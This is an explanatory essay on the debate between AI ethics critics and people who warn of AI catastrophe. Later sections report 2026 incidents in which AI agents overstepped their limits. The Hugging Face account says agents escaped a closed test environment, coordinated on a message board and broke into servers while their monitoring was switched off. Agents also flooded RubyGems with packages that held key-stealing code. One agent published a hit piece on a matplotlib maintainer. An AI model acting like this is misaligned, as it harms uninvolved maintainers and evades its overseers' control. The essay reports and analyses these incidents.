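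Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper introduced the term "stochastic parrot", replied to the letter on March 31. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru lost that job in a dispute over a draft of the paper (she says Google fired her; Google says she resigned), and Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later. Gebru then founded the research institute DAIR, which published the reply. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, as the reply is titled, attributes the harms from AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

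| | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that outsmart people, loss of control | Exploited workers and stolen data, synthetic media, power in the hands of a few |
| Blame | Labs racing one another | Companies and their owners, who want profit |
| Remedy | A pause, then regulators, outside audits, tracking of computing power, watermarks and liability | Transparency, accountability and rules against exploitative labor |
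| Loss of control | A serious risk | Hype |

The pause letter and the reply had more in common than their tone suggests. The letter said decisions about AI development must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", and the reply refused to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". The letter also proposed watermarks on generated media, which would have helped with one of the three harms the reply listed. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the reply supported some of the letter's proposals but said that fearmongering overshadowed them.

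They objected in particular to the letter's call for institutions that would help society cope with the disruption "that AI will cause". They answered that the race was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and that people could decide otherwise. This is a fair correction of the wording, but it does less damage to the letter's main request, because asking the labs to stop already assumes they have a choice.

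Other critics complained that a pause would do nothing about the harms of existing products. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave as examples misinformation spread through carelessness, the unpaid use of artworks, and leaks of private data, according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it also cared about discrimination, labor and concentrated wealth, and had supported the EU's AI Act. But the letter contains nothing specific for data labelers in Nairobi or programmers whose licenses Copilot ignored.

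The letter's backers also drew criticism. Elon Musk signed it, his foundation was the largest listed donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and he was setting up his own AI company that spring. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). No major lab announced a pause after the letter was published.

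### What the parrot paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models were getting too big. It first raised pollution, citing an estimate that one way of developing a translation model had emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five a year. Researchers at Google, which had an interest in the answer but also had the records, later put the real figure almost ninety times lower. The paper made a stronger case about who would be harmed, since the people most exposed to floods and heat were the least likely to have a model that worked in their language.

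Their second worry was the training data. The web overrepresents young people in rich countries, and it also overrepresents racist and sexist views. A company that collects more text than anyone can read can't say what is in it, and nobody can hold the company to account for what it doesn't know. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could document, a rule that would appeal to the Debian developers who wanted training data published.

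The parrot metaphor in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes from the paper's argument about meaning. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a model trained on text receives only the forms. It has no reader in mind and nothing to communicate, so the reader supplies the meaning. Bender and colleagues therefore called a language model a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probability. They gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them" in Hebrew. Because the translation was fluent, the police had no sign that it was wrong.

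### TESCREAL, criti-hype and *The AI Con*

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do nearly any mental task. Their answer was a set of beliefs they named TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four are hopes of enhancing human beings, settling space and creating superhuman minds. Rationalism and effective altruism are communities devoted to better reasoning and more effective charity, and longtermism is the view that the far future matters enormously. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces much of this thinking to Anglo-American eugenics and accuses its believers of using the language of "safety" to escape accountability.

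The paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, also argues that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot test whether an AGI is safe, because nobody has defined what an AGI is for. This engineering argument has nothing to do with eugenics, and the Future of Life Institute could have endorsed it, since its letter demanded that labs show their systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

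Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label “TESCREAL” groups together people who oppose each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants research to stop because he thinks AI will probably kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. The unusual premises they share reveal little about their positions, just as an outsider would learn little about American politics from knowing that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan adds that the real disagreement is about facts, since a person who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years needs no theory about trillions of future people to be alarmed.

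Torres, one of the two people behind the TESCREAL thesis, is also alarmed. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, at the current pace of technology, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and reports that they support a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That is a much longer pause than the Future of Life Institute asked for.

The term "criti-hype" is older and targets critics instead. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined it in 2021 for criticism that wildly exaggerates what a technology can do and so helps the companies selling it (Phillips, 2026, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). In a later essay, summarized in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology and then study whatever is newest rather than what is hurting people.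 Applied consistently, the term covers left-wing predictions that AI will soon take everyone's job as well as predictions of extinction. In the LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, Matt Scherer argues that employers use the fear of replacement to make people accept lower pay and harder work, and that policymakers should therefore reject the hype behind that fear.

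Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put these ideas into a popular book, *The AI Con*, in 2025. On the radio station KQED they described AI's boosters and its doomers as two sides of the same coin, since both treat an all-powerful machine as inevitable. They also dislike the term "artificial intelligence". Bender sometimes says "SALAMI" instead, an acronym borrowed from another critic, and asks whether the SALAMI understands. The joke is a good illustration of how a name can shape people's judgment of a technology. But "SALAMI" is also a loaded name, because it makes the idea that the system understands sound silly before anyone has examined it.

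### How these ideas reached free software circles

Many programmers have seen the arguments of a 2021 linguistics paper on a forum, though few will have read the paper itself. The Lemmy server awful.systems hosts SneerClub, whose members moved there from Reddit and make fun of rationalists and their fear of AI. David Gerard, who helps run the server, also writes Pivot to AI, a site of short, scornful news items about AI products that don't work. Lemmy servers exchange posts, so someone who joined a server to talk about Linux can come across all this without looking for it.

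People share longer essays the same way. In a thread cross-posted from a server called Beehaw, one poster shared an article by Cory Doctorow because they disapproved of the newspaper's paywall. Doctorow (2025) recalls wasting two years explaining why cryptocurrency was stupid. Its fans first told him he didn't understand it, then accused him of being a paid shill. Gerard was also known for attacking cryptocurrency before he turned to AI, and Codeberg acted against both technologies in the same month.

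That history explains much of the mood. People who had already heard one round of worthless promises from Silicon Valley, often from the same investors, had reason to assume the next round was worthless too. That was a sensible assumption to start with, but they still needed to re-examine the product every few months.

Free software groups also took up the argument. *Stochastic Parrots vs Intelligence* (2023), published by FSFLA, the Free Software Foundation's Latin American sister organization, says that machine learning finds what is common, which is "only vaguely correlated with what is intelligent". It predicts that models will get worse as they train on one another's output. Models have instead improved, partly because developers filter their data and train on tasks whose answers a program can check.

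### Do language models understand?

Bender and colleagues based their argument on evidence as well as theory. Researchers had found that some models did well on comprehension tests by picking up accidental clues in the wording, and did badly without them. A high score in 2021 was therefore weak evidence of understanding.

The idea that these systems only repeat remembered phrases in a likely order doesn't explain how Anthropic's scanner found a serious flaw in curl. The flaw's location wasn't written down anywhere, so the scanner had to work out what curl would do with its memory after a failed upload. Claude's rewrite of chardet is similar evidence, because the new program had to do the same job as the old one with almost none of the same code.

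The premise about training is also out of date. GPT-3 learned from text alone, but newer models also learn from whether their programs run and their answers are right, which gives them information beyond words. Models can also learn more from text alone than the paper allowed. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that it kept track of the board internally, and when they altered this internal record, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered position. Othello is far simpler than the real world, but the phrase "it only predicts the next word" describes a model's output and explains little about what the model must work out to predict well. For example, a program that reliably predicts the last line of a long multiplication has to multiply somehow.

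None of this shows that a model means what it writes or has any experience of writing it. The scanner that found curl's hidden flaws also proposed a patch that would have created a new one, which suggests it didn't fully understand its own warning. If understanding requires an intention to communicate, as Bender and colleagues thought, then no bug report can prove them wrong. But their claim then can't be used to predict what a model will be unable to do, so it doesn't support the people who cite it to show that AI can't take a programmer's job or break into a computer.

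### Danger without understanding

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," by Bender and colleagues, has a section on the harm that fluent nonsense from language models can do, including an arrest. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whom the pause letter also cited, objected to the letter but told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen existential problems such as climate change.

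The Future of Life Institute had a good example in its FAQ. In 2022 researchers took a model that designed medicines and showed that it could design chemical weapons instead. That model could not hold a conversation, and nobody would claim that it understood what a poison does to a family. (It produced only designs. Someone would still have had to make the substances, which is much harder than printing a formula.)

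Skeptics can make a narrower claim, that a system without understanding can't form plans and so can't escape anyone's control, but a chess program plans well enough to beat every human alive without knowing that it is playing a game. How much harm a system can do, even one that skeptics call autocomplete, depends on how well it carries out a series of steps, what it has access to, and whether it stays within its instructions. By September 2026 OpenAI had admitted that agents it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and hacked another company, despite explicit orders not to go online.

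It would be just as wrong to treat a hacking incident as evidence that AI will cause human extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would have to act in the physical world for a long time against people trying to stop it, and finding a flaw in curl is little evidence that it could. In Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects such dangers to arrive slowly enough for people to see them coming and change course. The escapes of 2026 partly support his view, since they were the kind of early warning he had in mind, but his optimism depends on people treating them as one.

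### Who gains when companies warn of extinction

A shorter statement followed in May 2023, two months after the pause letter, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), its more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It set out no action for either man to take. To anyone who already suspected that fear of AI was advertising, the list of names was close to an admission that it was.

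Doctorow holds a mild form of this view. He writes in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) that worrying about intelligent machines is "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy", though he recognizes some of the people who do worry as kindred spirits. After OpenAI's agents escaped, the British socialist writer Richard Seymour more bluntly called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said the companies had used such claims for publicity for more than a decade.

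A speaker's motive does affect how far to trust them. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger were real, the warning is not evidence either way, and a listener should be as worried after hearing it as before, not less. Similarly, oil companies have praised solar power to improve their image, but their motive is not evidence that solar panels don't work.

What the warning asks for also matters. A company can get publicity from a statement that commits nobody to anything, but a pause on training is expensive if the company sells each new model as an improvement on the last. Attributing the call for a pause to selfish motives doesn't explain very much, because the theory fits opposite motives equally well. A freeze at the level of GPT-4 would have preserved OpenAI's lead, or given Musk's new company time to catch up.

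Many of the people who warn about extinction have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the May statement, had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Phillips points to independent academics and to Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about AI's threat to the banking system. He also describes Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who gave up a job at Anthropic, one of the world's richest startups, to say that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon added. His resignation is good evidence of sincerity but only modest evidence that the belief is true, because sincere experts have been wrong before.

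### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, made this objection in 2023, saying in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". The editors of *Nature* agreed that summer and, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

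*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether this happens to ordinary readers, using three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

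The doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Concern about present harms should have fallen if fear of catastrophe displaced it. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

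One result in the second study pointed toward distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third study, which had more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, and their data don't support a much stronger claim.

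Reading five headlines on a paid survey site is also very different from following three years of news. More importantly, Myers West was talking about regulators. A committee that spends its hearing on runaway machines can't use that time to question companies about wages in Kenya. The participants in these experiments could worry about both problems at once, and had no budget or schedule to divide between them. Hoes qualified her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

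The UK's AI Security Institute has moved from evaluating ethical concerns to evaluating cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips cites this shift as a sign that credible people take the danger seriously, but a supporter of Myers West could cite it as an example of a public agency dropping present harms in favor of future ones. This is only one case, and governments have other reasons to lose interest in bias, but answering the question requires this kind of evidence.

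Campaigners have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and reported that concern rises when AI is presented as a threat to jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have never produced a lasting mass movement. The anti-nuclear activists Benford studied had similar trouble with frightening messages. A person who fears extinction may therefore do better to campaign about layoffs, so the two causes are not necessarily rivals.

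### The left argues with itself in 2026

In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in February, Kagan-Kans (2026) accused the left of refusing to think about the most important technology of the age. He quoted versions of the claim that chatbots only rearrange text from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, and held Bender chiefly responsible for spreading it. He wrote that this view might have been defensible in 2023, when chatbots were closer to toys. By 2026, he argued, it had become an excuse to mock and ignore AI, which let the political right decide what should be done about it.

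*Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* answered the charge soon afterward and noted that Transformer, the newsletter that had published it, belongs to the effective altruist movement. Aftermath, a site about video games and internet culture, published a reply by a self-described "hard leftist and gadget lover" to the related complaint that the left hates technology. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy found one of the rebuttals persuasive but thought progressives could still lose the argument because they had no clear story to tell about AI.

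Kagan-Kans is right about the magazines. Their account of what AI can do was out of date when he quoted it and is more so now. But his charge against the left in general leaves out most of what left-wing people have done about AI. By the time he made it, screenwriters had won contract terms on chatbots, Kenyan data workers had formed an association, and Microsoft employees had lost their jobs over cloud contracts. None of them needed a theory of machine intelligence. The left still lacked an answer to what it would want if the companies succeeded.

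In *The left need sharper AI politics*, a New York Times columnist expects no full "leftism for the AI era" until AI changes the economy much more than it has. The left-wing writer Freddie deBoer had argued that a very large change won't need anyone to shout about it. The columnist replied that the change might come as a flood instead of a slowly rising sea. This is probably the most useful way to put the disagreement, since a movement that can't tell whether change will be sudden or gradual has little to lose by planning for sudden change.

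In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman complains that skeptics who give up on "it's just a silly parrot" immediately start calling AI a bubble. He responds that four American companies will spend three times the entire cost of the Marshall Plan on AI infrastructure in 2026. That spending shows how strongly investors believe in AI, but investors believed in railways too, and many of them lost everything even though the trains still ran.

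The dispute resumed in September. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, OpenAI's agents had just escaped, and Seymour had given his opinion. Nathan Robinson, who publishes the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, asked how exactly AI would kill literally everyone, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory and make a virus.

Leigh Phillips answered both men in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He accepted that people had heard false alarms before, about overpopulation, the Y2K bug, self-copying nanomachines and black holes from a particle accelerator. (Y2K is a poor example, since disaster failed to arrive partly because programmers spent years fixing the code.) But in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolves were real, and the villagers' mistake was to stop checking. Phillips argued that a plausible story about a company's motives doesn't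 excuse people from examining the evidence.

That answers Seymour, who offered only the motive, but it doesn't quite answer Robinson. Phillips says that one can doubt extinction and still expect far greater dangers than the skeptics admit. His examples, banks and cyberattacks, fall well short of extinction. People who do fear extinction usually reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which move will beat them. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes an opponent who is far stronger and wants to win, and no one has yet shown Robinson that AI would meet either condition. His question is a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but not zero, and even a small chance of it would justify much more caution than anyone would ask for with a faulty chatbot.

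Other anti-corporate writers have stopped relying on the idea that AI doesn't work. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix points out that "hype" is a claim about what a technology can do, and that ending all the exaggeration would solve hardly any of the problems. A second *Jacobin* article that month, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), treats mass unemployment and security threats as real and concludes that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power.

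Matthew Butterick, who sued GitHub over Copilot, makes the most far-reaching argument. *Extinction-level capitalism* argues that AI threatens democracy if it works exactly as intended, even if nobody uses it maliciously, because it would concentrate capital irreversibly. This argument depends on AI being very powerful, so anyone who accepts it has to reject the view that language models are merely "stochastic parrots".

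## AI agents that harmed open source projects in 2026

The question of whether AI could slip out of human control became less abstract for free software developers in 2026. In February an AI agent attacked a volunteer's reputation. Agents flooded a package registry in May, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, the main host of open-weight models. (An agent is a language model set up to act by itself, for example by running commands or posting to websites, until it has finished a task.)

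### A refused patch at matplotlib

An AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because it came from an AI agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. In the 1,100-word post, the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" (quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*).

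Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners, as LLVM's developers do with their "good first issues". Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

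It is less certain that the agent wrote the attack unprompted. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open source program that gives each agent a file describing its personality, which both the owner and the agent can edit. The default text includes "have opinions". In a later part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh showed that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the post eight hours into that period. That is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have typed one instruction. The operator later came forward anonymously and described a setup with minimal supervision, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt.

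Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether a person ordered the attack. If someone did, he argues, one person with a hundred agents can now harass thousands of people without being traced. A reader of his blog who signed as "ag" strongly disagreed. In ag's view, the agent's owner had very probably arranged the attack to scare maintainers into complying, and talk of autonomy lets people pass off deliberate misconduct as a mistake.

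About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw about the post took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica then covered the affair in an article that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. It withdrew the article and apologized.

### The flood at RubyGems

RubyGems is the registry where Ruby programmers publish and download shared code packages. On May 12, its maintainers stopped accepting new accounts because automated accounts were uploading junk packages. The Hacker News quoted Maciej Mensfeld of the security team, who called the uploads a "major malicious attack" and said some of the packages contained exploits.

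The team removed more than 500 packages and blocked the accounts behind them. SecurityWeek reported that the team kept sign-ups closed while it tightened the limits on creating accounts and set up a firewall, then reopened sign-ups on May 16. Existing users could publish and install packages throughout.

Estimates of the RubyGems attack's size differ widely. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) counts more than 2,000 packages submitted on May 11 and 12. Mend, a security company that helped with the cleanup, reported tens of thousands from thousands of accounts in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. Mend may have seen packages that never became public, but it was also advertising the product that had raised the alarm, so the lower figure is safer.

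At the time, nobody knew what the attack was for. The packages collected public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Socket, another security company, considered whether the attack was spam, an experimental worm, a misused scraper or a deliberate test of the registry.

Kitts and colleagues reported on September 11 that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names and that fifteen listed "oai" as the author. That alone proves little, since anyone could have added the label. Stronger evidence came from a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over as a message board, an incident OpenAI had already confirmed. Agents that returned to RubyGems in June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May agents fetched different files, but the files and the methods were similar. The evidence linking OpenAI to the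 May flood was therefore circumstantial until the company confirmed its involvement. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that RubyGems still says it can't tell from its own evidence who wrote the packages.

OpenAI disputed how the incident was characterized more than it disputed the facts. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". One such task was reading a council's agenda, which is benign, but the agents did it by running their code on the servers of a Ruby documentation site. Some packages also contained code for stealing other users' API keys, the credentials that let a program publish under someone's name.

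Kitts and colleagues don't know whether any theft succeeded. According to Adlam in *RubyGems May Attack*, RubyGems found no evidence of one, but RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) says the access logs cover only a recent window. Adlam also reports that Aaron Patterson, a core developer of Ruby, read the code and saw that it used its own key when it found no other, so a later upload doesn't prove a theft. The advisory disclosed the flaw in July without connecting it to the flood. RubyGems had fixed the flaw on July 9 and revoked the older keys it could have exposed.

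The three researchers understood from people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison (2026) thought OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its logs after two similar incidents, or knew about it and chose not to say. He considered both bad. OpenAI's earlier account of the Hugging Face break-in offers some support for the first explanation, because the earliest unintended internet access in its timeline is dated May 26, three weeks after the first package appeared on RubyGems. The RubyGems agents may have belonged to a separate experiment, but in that case OpenAI had two groups of agents to find and had reported only one.

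### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Each agent worked in a closed environment and had to exploit a flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and searched other companies' servers for solutions.

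*Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* recounts that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took over two and a half days. The agents obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and on July 21 the company publicly said its models were responsible.

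The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the hidden text but had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. By September, Hugging Face's security page had a note, quoted by Willison, that told visiting agents there was "no need to hack us" and directed them to a public hacking benchmark.

OpenAI was fairly open about its own role. In late May, a team noticed messages between agents and internet access that was forbidden, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't understand what these signs meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring system, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. The company says the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure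 when they ran with the setup that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control and paused some of its training.

### How developers described the incidents

The blog post *The worst people with the best AI* calls the Hugging Face break-in an IT crime committed by OpenAI's researchers, with agents as their tool. Its author argues that the agents didn't act on their own, just as a car doesn't drive itself into a crowd. The author first gave OpenAI credit for explaining itself in public, but largely withdrew it after learning more about why the company had owned up so quickly.

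A dangerous animal is a closer comparison than a car, because the researchers weren't steering toward Hugging Face. In English and American law, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the harm it does, even if the cage was sound and the owner didn't want it to escape. That rule suits the author's purpose better than criminal law, under which a prosecutor would usually have to prove that someone meant to break into a computer.

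Developers who deal with security focused more on response time. In *RubyGems Open Source Supply Chain Security and OpenAI*, Rietta (2026), whose company has contributed code to RubyGems, agreed that OpenAI's lack of intent was a poor defense, but was mainly concerned that projects now have hours instead of weeks to fix a serious flaw. Rietta is probably right, and the extra work falls to maintainers, who didn't cause the problem.

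The complaint about free labor fits these events well. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes matplotlib's volunteers as already facing a surge of AI-generated code. The RubyGems team spent days cleaning up after someone else's experiment without being told whose it was, then had to investigate the same attack again in September. These incidents differ from the AI slop that maintainers like Stenberg had complained about, because there is no careless contributor to ban.

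Others saw the events as evidence of a loss of control over AI. Shambaugh calls his case "misaligned AI behavior in the wild". AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. In *Misaligned PRs*, Matt (apparently Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded the blogging software WordPress) wrote that people had read stories about misaligned AIs but "this is breaking containment".

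The programmer jmason (2026) at first found the matplotlib affair quite funny, because an agent was making such a fuss over a closed request. He then decided that Shambaugh had an extremely important point about what other agents would make of the post when they looked up Shambaugh's name. He came to see the harm as more serious, which needn't involve any belief about human extinction.

Many people remained skeptical. 404 Media thought such agents were overhyped, with some reason, since much of the activity on a social network supposedly for agents had turned out to be human. In July OpenSourceMalware, a security project, described its field as skeptical of OpenAI's account, and Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, shared a commentary whose title raised the question of whether the episode was "a very bad marketing stunt". Jacen (2026) still considered the labs' claims about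 their models' abilities open to debate.

That doubt was reasonable in February, when the main evidence was one anonymous account's behavior. It was harder to maintain by the end of August. Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately investigated the models' behavior. The theory of a stunt also has trouble with RubyGems, because a company looking for publicity would hardly have left outsiders to discover that attack four months later. (These are all individual reactions, mostly from people who blog about software, so they don't show how opinion divides among FOSS developers generally.)

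### Why the same facts fit both frames

Negligence and loss of control sound like rival explanations, but both can use the same parts of OpenAI's report.

| What happened | As corporate negligence | As loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring didn't cover the tests | OpenAI had a safeguard and left it off | Control depended on people remembering to turn it on |
| Staff saw warning signs in May | The company handled them badly | Even specialists missed what the signs meant |
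| Agents worked together without permission | OpenAI had trained models to cooperate | The habit spread to settings where nobody had allowed it |
| Agents went on after getting the hidden text | OpenAI gave them tasks that may have had no solution | They pursued a mistaken guess about their grader at other people's expense |

The two columns are compatible, because a company can be negligent by failing to control what it has built. The two sides disagree about whether a more careful company would have been safe. OpenAI's figures support the accountability side for the models of summer 2026, since ordinary precautions would apparently have prevented most of the damage. But those figures come from a company that thought its test environment was closed, and the precautions may work less well on the next model.

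According to the report, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. This is hard to explain by carelessness alone. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the break-ins "clearly unethical". The refusals didn't stop the group, but they could be read as evidence that training taught some restraint, which more training might strengthen.

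### Remedies that both sides can support

A duty to disclose AI incidents is the easiest to agree on. Hugging Face waited five days after announcing its break-in for the responsible party to be publicly identified, and RubyGems waited four months. People who distrust companies want such a duty because victims deserve to know, as do people who fear catastrophe, because near misses show where control is failing. The duty would have to include telling the victim. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators, but that doesn't ensure that an affected package registry is told.

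Liability has similar appeal but is harder to set at a useful level. If ten people had each spent forty hours on the RubyGems cleanup at $100 an hour, their work would have cost $40,000, which is very little money for OpenAI. Damages based on actual losses therefore give a rich company little reason to be careful. People who fear catastrophe have another reason to want large penalties for small incidents, since nobody could collect damages after a large enough one.

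Courts also need someone to hold liable. Shambaugh wants AI agents to identify themselves, their operators to be traceable and legally responsible, and platforms to enforce this. These rules might have identified the operator in the matplotlib case. But GitHub can't trace every agent's operator without checking which accounts belong to people, and some free software contributors have always preferred not to give their names. The proposal would work better if platforms required identification only for accounts that are declared to be automated or behave as if they were, though a determined operator could still hide.

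Limits on testing would address the two OpenAI incidents most directly. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Both groups could ask lawmakers to make such rules compulsory and let outsiders check them. However, rules for laboratories wouldn't have stopped crabby-rathbun, because its owner ran it with a free program and wasn't paying attention.

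### Where the two sides part

People mainly concerned with corporate accountability could be satisfied once OpenAI tests its models safely, reports accidents and pays for the damage, even if it then builds stronger models. People who expect safeguards to fail as models improve also want a say in whether OpenAI trains those models at all. In August the company's largest planned training run was on hold, but OpenAI alone would decide when to restart it.

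They also disagree about open weights. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyze the records of the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the material, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This gives free software supporters a strong example of why people need tools that no company can switch off. Jacen also concludes that slowing or halting American development won't solve the problem, because open models will still exist and Chinese companies won't stop.

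Shambaugh, who maintains free software, worries about the same open models, because the filters that hindered Hugging Face also make commercial chatbots refuse to write attacks like the one on him. OpenAI also warned that open models would soon be as capable as the ones that escaped. That warning matters to anyone who runs a package registry, even if, as a critic might suspect, OpenAI was shifting attention to its competitors. Jacen is right that a halt in one country would be incomplete, but further releases could still do harm, because each stronger open model gives careless owners a more capable agent.

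## California's SB 1047 and the split over open models

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that raised the question of whether the publisher of an open model should be responsible for what other people do with it. Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill divided people who distrust AI companies. Unions and actors supported it, while Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed it, and both sides said they were standing up to Big Tech.

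### What the bill required

Under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was "covered" only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to an official analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The developer of a covered model would have had to:

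- write a safety plan before training began and publish it, with secrets removed;
- be able to shut the model down;
- test the model before release, and not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours;
- let employees warn the state about dangers without punishing them.

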